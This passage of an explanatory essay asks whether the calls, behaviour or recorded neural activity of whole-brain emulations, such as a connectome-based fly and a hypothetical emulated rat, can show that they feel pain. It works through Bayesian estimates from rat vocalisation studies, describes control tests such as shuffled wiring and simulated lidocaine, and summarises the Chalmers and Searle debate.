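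An untrained interface removes the problem of training, but its rules may still produce most of the behaviour. Minnick and colleagues used fixed rules to connect their fly's nervous system to its body, and the fly found far more odour sources with its real wiring than with shuffled wiring. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the system and found that a hand-written rule steered the fly by comparing the smell on its two sides. The nervous system supplied only one number, which set how strongly the fly turned towards or away from the smell.

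Minnick and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When they set that number by hand, flies with shuffled wiring reached an average of 2.55 of the three odour sources, up from 0.10. Their shuffle therefore showed that the number depended on the wiring, but not that the nervous system worked out where to go.

A simulated rat might squeak only because a rule plays a stored recording whenever one number in its brain model passes a threshold. Shuffling the model's wiring might keep the number below the threshold and silence the rat, which would look like proof that the brain model produced the squeak. Researchers could check by raising the number past the threshold themselves while the wiring is still shuffled. If the rat then squeaked perfectly, the brain model was only triggering the recording.

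### How much does silence lower the chance of pain?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a probability. Its odds form is:

**odds of pain afterwards = odds of pain beforehand × likelihood ratio**

The odds of pain are the probability that an animal is in pain divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. The likelihood ratio for silence is the share of animals in pain that stay silent divided by the share of pain-free animals that stay silent.

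Suppose that 9% of solitary rats in pain give long 22-kHz calls, as in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, and that no pain-free rats do. An observer who hears none of these calls for half an hour, after starting with a 50% estimate, can work out the new probability in three steps:

1. The likelihood ratio is 0.91 ÷ 1.00 = 0.91.
2. The new odds are 1 × 0.91 = 0.91.
3. The new probability is 0.91 ÷ (1 + 0.91), or about 48%.

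An observer who started at 90% would end at 89%, and one who started at 10% would end at 9%.

Listening for longer helps only if the rat has an independent chance of calling in each half-hour. In that case, ten silent half-hours would lower a 50% estimate that the rat is in pain to 28%. But if some rats never give this call, the tenth silent half-hour adds no evidence beyond the first. Repeated runs of one saved emulation have the same problem because they all use the same rat.

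The figures also come from small samples. Five of 56 rats in pain gave long calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. If it were 20%, silence would lower the 50% estimate that an animal is in pain to 44%.

The zero for pain-free rats is less certain, since it comes from only eight untreated males recorded alone. Even if 31% of such rats gave long calls, about one group of eight in 20 would contain no callers. The likelihood ratio for silence would then be 0.91 ÷ 0.69, or 1.32, which would raise the estimate to 57%. Yu and colleagues also recorded 18 untreated males in pairs, and none of them gave a long call. If being in a pair doesn't affect calling, including these rats reduces the highest plausible rate from 31% to about 11%, and silence would barely change the estimate.

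Silence is weak evidence about whether a rat is in pain, whichever of these figures is right. What a long call shows depends much more on how often pain-free rats make one. If they never did, a single call would prove that the rat was in pain. But if 11% did, calls would be slightly more common in pain-free rats than in rats in pain. *Preclinical Neuropathic Pain Assessment* reports criticism that handling, stress and the expectation of something unpleasant also cause alarm calls, so the true rate in pain-free rats depends on what else has happened to them.

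An emulated rat may also stay silent because its voice is broken. This possibility matters most when the sign is normally reliable. In Laine's experiment, 12 of 13 living males called after the strongest shocks. If an observer initially puts the chance that an emulated rat has registered such a shock at 50%, silence lowers that estimate to 7% if the voice certainly works, but only to 35% if there is a 50% chance that it works.

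### When a broken voice looks like pain

A fault in how calls are produced or recorded can also make a healthy emulation seem to be in pain. In Yu's study, healthy rats made many short calls in a new chamber, while rats in pain made fewer. An emulated rat that hardly calls might therefore have a sore paw, or it might have a badly modelled larynx. Its brain model might also lack the dopamine that starts 50-kHz calls, or the recording software might remove high frequencies. An observer who knew only the results from living rats might give virtual painkillers to an uninjured emulation.

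The simplest way to check whether an emulation's voice works is to count its calls before any injury. If the voice is broken from the start, the emulation will make too few calls then too. The builders can also stimulate the neurons that start each type of call and listen for the right sound.

The pattern of calling over time may help too. Healthy rats called most in their first five minutes, then gradually less. If a fault in the simulated voice dropped half of all calls at random, the number of calls would halve but this pattern would remain. Pain changed the pattern in one of Yu's groups. Half an hour after an injection that inflamed a paw, the rats made very few 50-kHz calls in the first five minutes and most between the tenth and fifteenth. This was a single group of eight rats, so the difference is only suggestive.

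Simulating lidocaine would be a stronger test. In living rats, numbing the paw before the injury kept the number of calls normal. In an emulation, researchers could repeat the injury with that paw's nociceptors switched off. If the calls returned to normal, the voice must work and signals from the paw must have suppressed it. If they did not, the voice might be faulty, or the pain might come from somewhere else.

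### Reading the brain instead of listening

An observer can record every neuron in a simulated brain, so they need not rely on the voice. Activity in the neurons that trigger a squeak would be visible even if the simulated mouse had no larynx. Measuring this activity directly avoids the trained voice, the model of airflow and the limits of audio recording. It may still depend on whether another mouse is nearby, though activity linked more directly to pain might not.

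Minnick and colleagues tested their fly's nervous system in this way before giving it a body. They stimulated 15 pathways with known functions and recorded the neurons at the other end. They set the standard for success in advance and repeated each test with the wiring shuffled. Seven of the 15 passed. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons, for example, activated the neuron that extends the mouthparts, but only with the real wiring.

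One of the failures shows why checking the neural command for a movement can be better than watching the body. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump fired as it should, but the motor neuron for the jump did not respond. In living flies, electrical junctions help connect the two neurons, and the connectome does not include these junctions. Someone watching the fly's legs might have concluded that the fly had not detected the threat.

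The signal can also fail earlier in the pathway. Muñoz Arias showed an approaching disc to models based on a male and a female fly. The male model signalled take-off in all 16 runs under each of 12 conditions, but the female model never did. Minnick and colleagues had used the same female connectome and made its escape neuron fire by stimulating visual neurons directly. The fault in Muñoz Arias's female model was therefore probably between the simulated eye and those visual neurons. If an emulated rat stays silent after a pinch, recordings at several points along the pathway could also show where the signal stopped.

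An observer has to know what the recorded brain activity means. Linssen and Koene (2025) note in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that researchers cannot yet generally work out what neurons' firing means. For example, the anterior cingulate cortex is active both in mice in pain and in bystanders, so its activity alone would not show which mouse was injured.

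Activity that looks like lasting pain might also come from a fault in the model. When Minnick and colleagues gave their emulated fly a weak smell signal, about two thirds of the neurons it uses to learn odours began firing and kept firing after the signal stopped. If an emulated rat had a similar fault in its pain pathways, a brief pinch could set off activity that never ended.

Researchers would therefore need to record the same neurons in living rats before a paw injury, after it, and after numbing the paw with lidocaine. A useful pattern would appear with the injury and disappear when the paw was numb. Researchers would also have to rule out patterns caused by fear, illness or movement before looking for the pattern in an emulation with the same injury.

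If researchers used a trained program to recognise the pattern, they would also have to test it on a scrambled brain. Otherwise, the program might detect pain in almost any network, just as a trained voice might produce squeaks from almost any network. Even a well-tested pattern would depend partly on behaviour, because researchers can only tell whether a drug has helped a rat from how the rat behaves.

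### Can behaviour ever show that an emulation feels pain?

People judge from behaviour whether other people and animals are in pain, and they rarely demand proof of feeling. Many philosophers would apply the same standard to an emulation if its behaviour had the same causes as a living animal's. David Chalmers supports this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so they keep insisting that a pinch hurts. It would be strange if their pain had faded while they went on sincerely reporting it. Linssen and Koene similarly say that a detailed, faithful simulation of a human brain would experience sensations, though they assume this rather than argue for it.

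The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a process is not the same as producing it. A simulated rainstorm, for example, gets nobody wet. If pain depends on some physical property of living brains, a perfect emulation of a rat could squeak when pinched and fall quiet after virtual lidocaine, yet feel nothing. Neither behavioural tests nor recordings from its simulated neurons could reveal this, because its behaviour and neural activity would match those of a rat that did feel pain.

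Searle's example of simulated rain does not settle the matter, because simulating some processes also carries them out. A simulated calculator, for instance, really does add. The two sides disagree about whether pain is more like rain or more like addition, and a simulated animal's calls cannot resolve that disagreement.

Behaviour can help show whether an emulation's calls have the same causes as a rat's. If they do, someone who agrees with Sandberg that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal has enough reason to treat it as an animal in pain. Someone who thinks only living tissue can feel would not be convinced. But both should reject a squeak as evidence of pain if a trained voice produces it just as readily from a scrambled brain.
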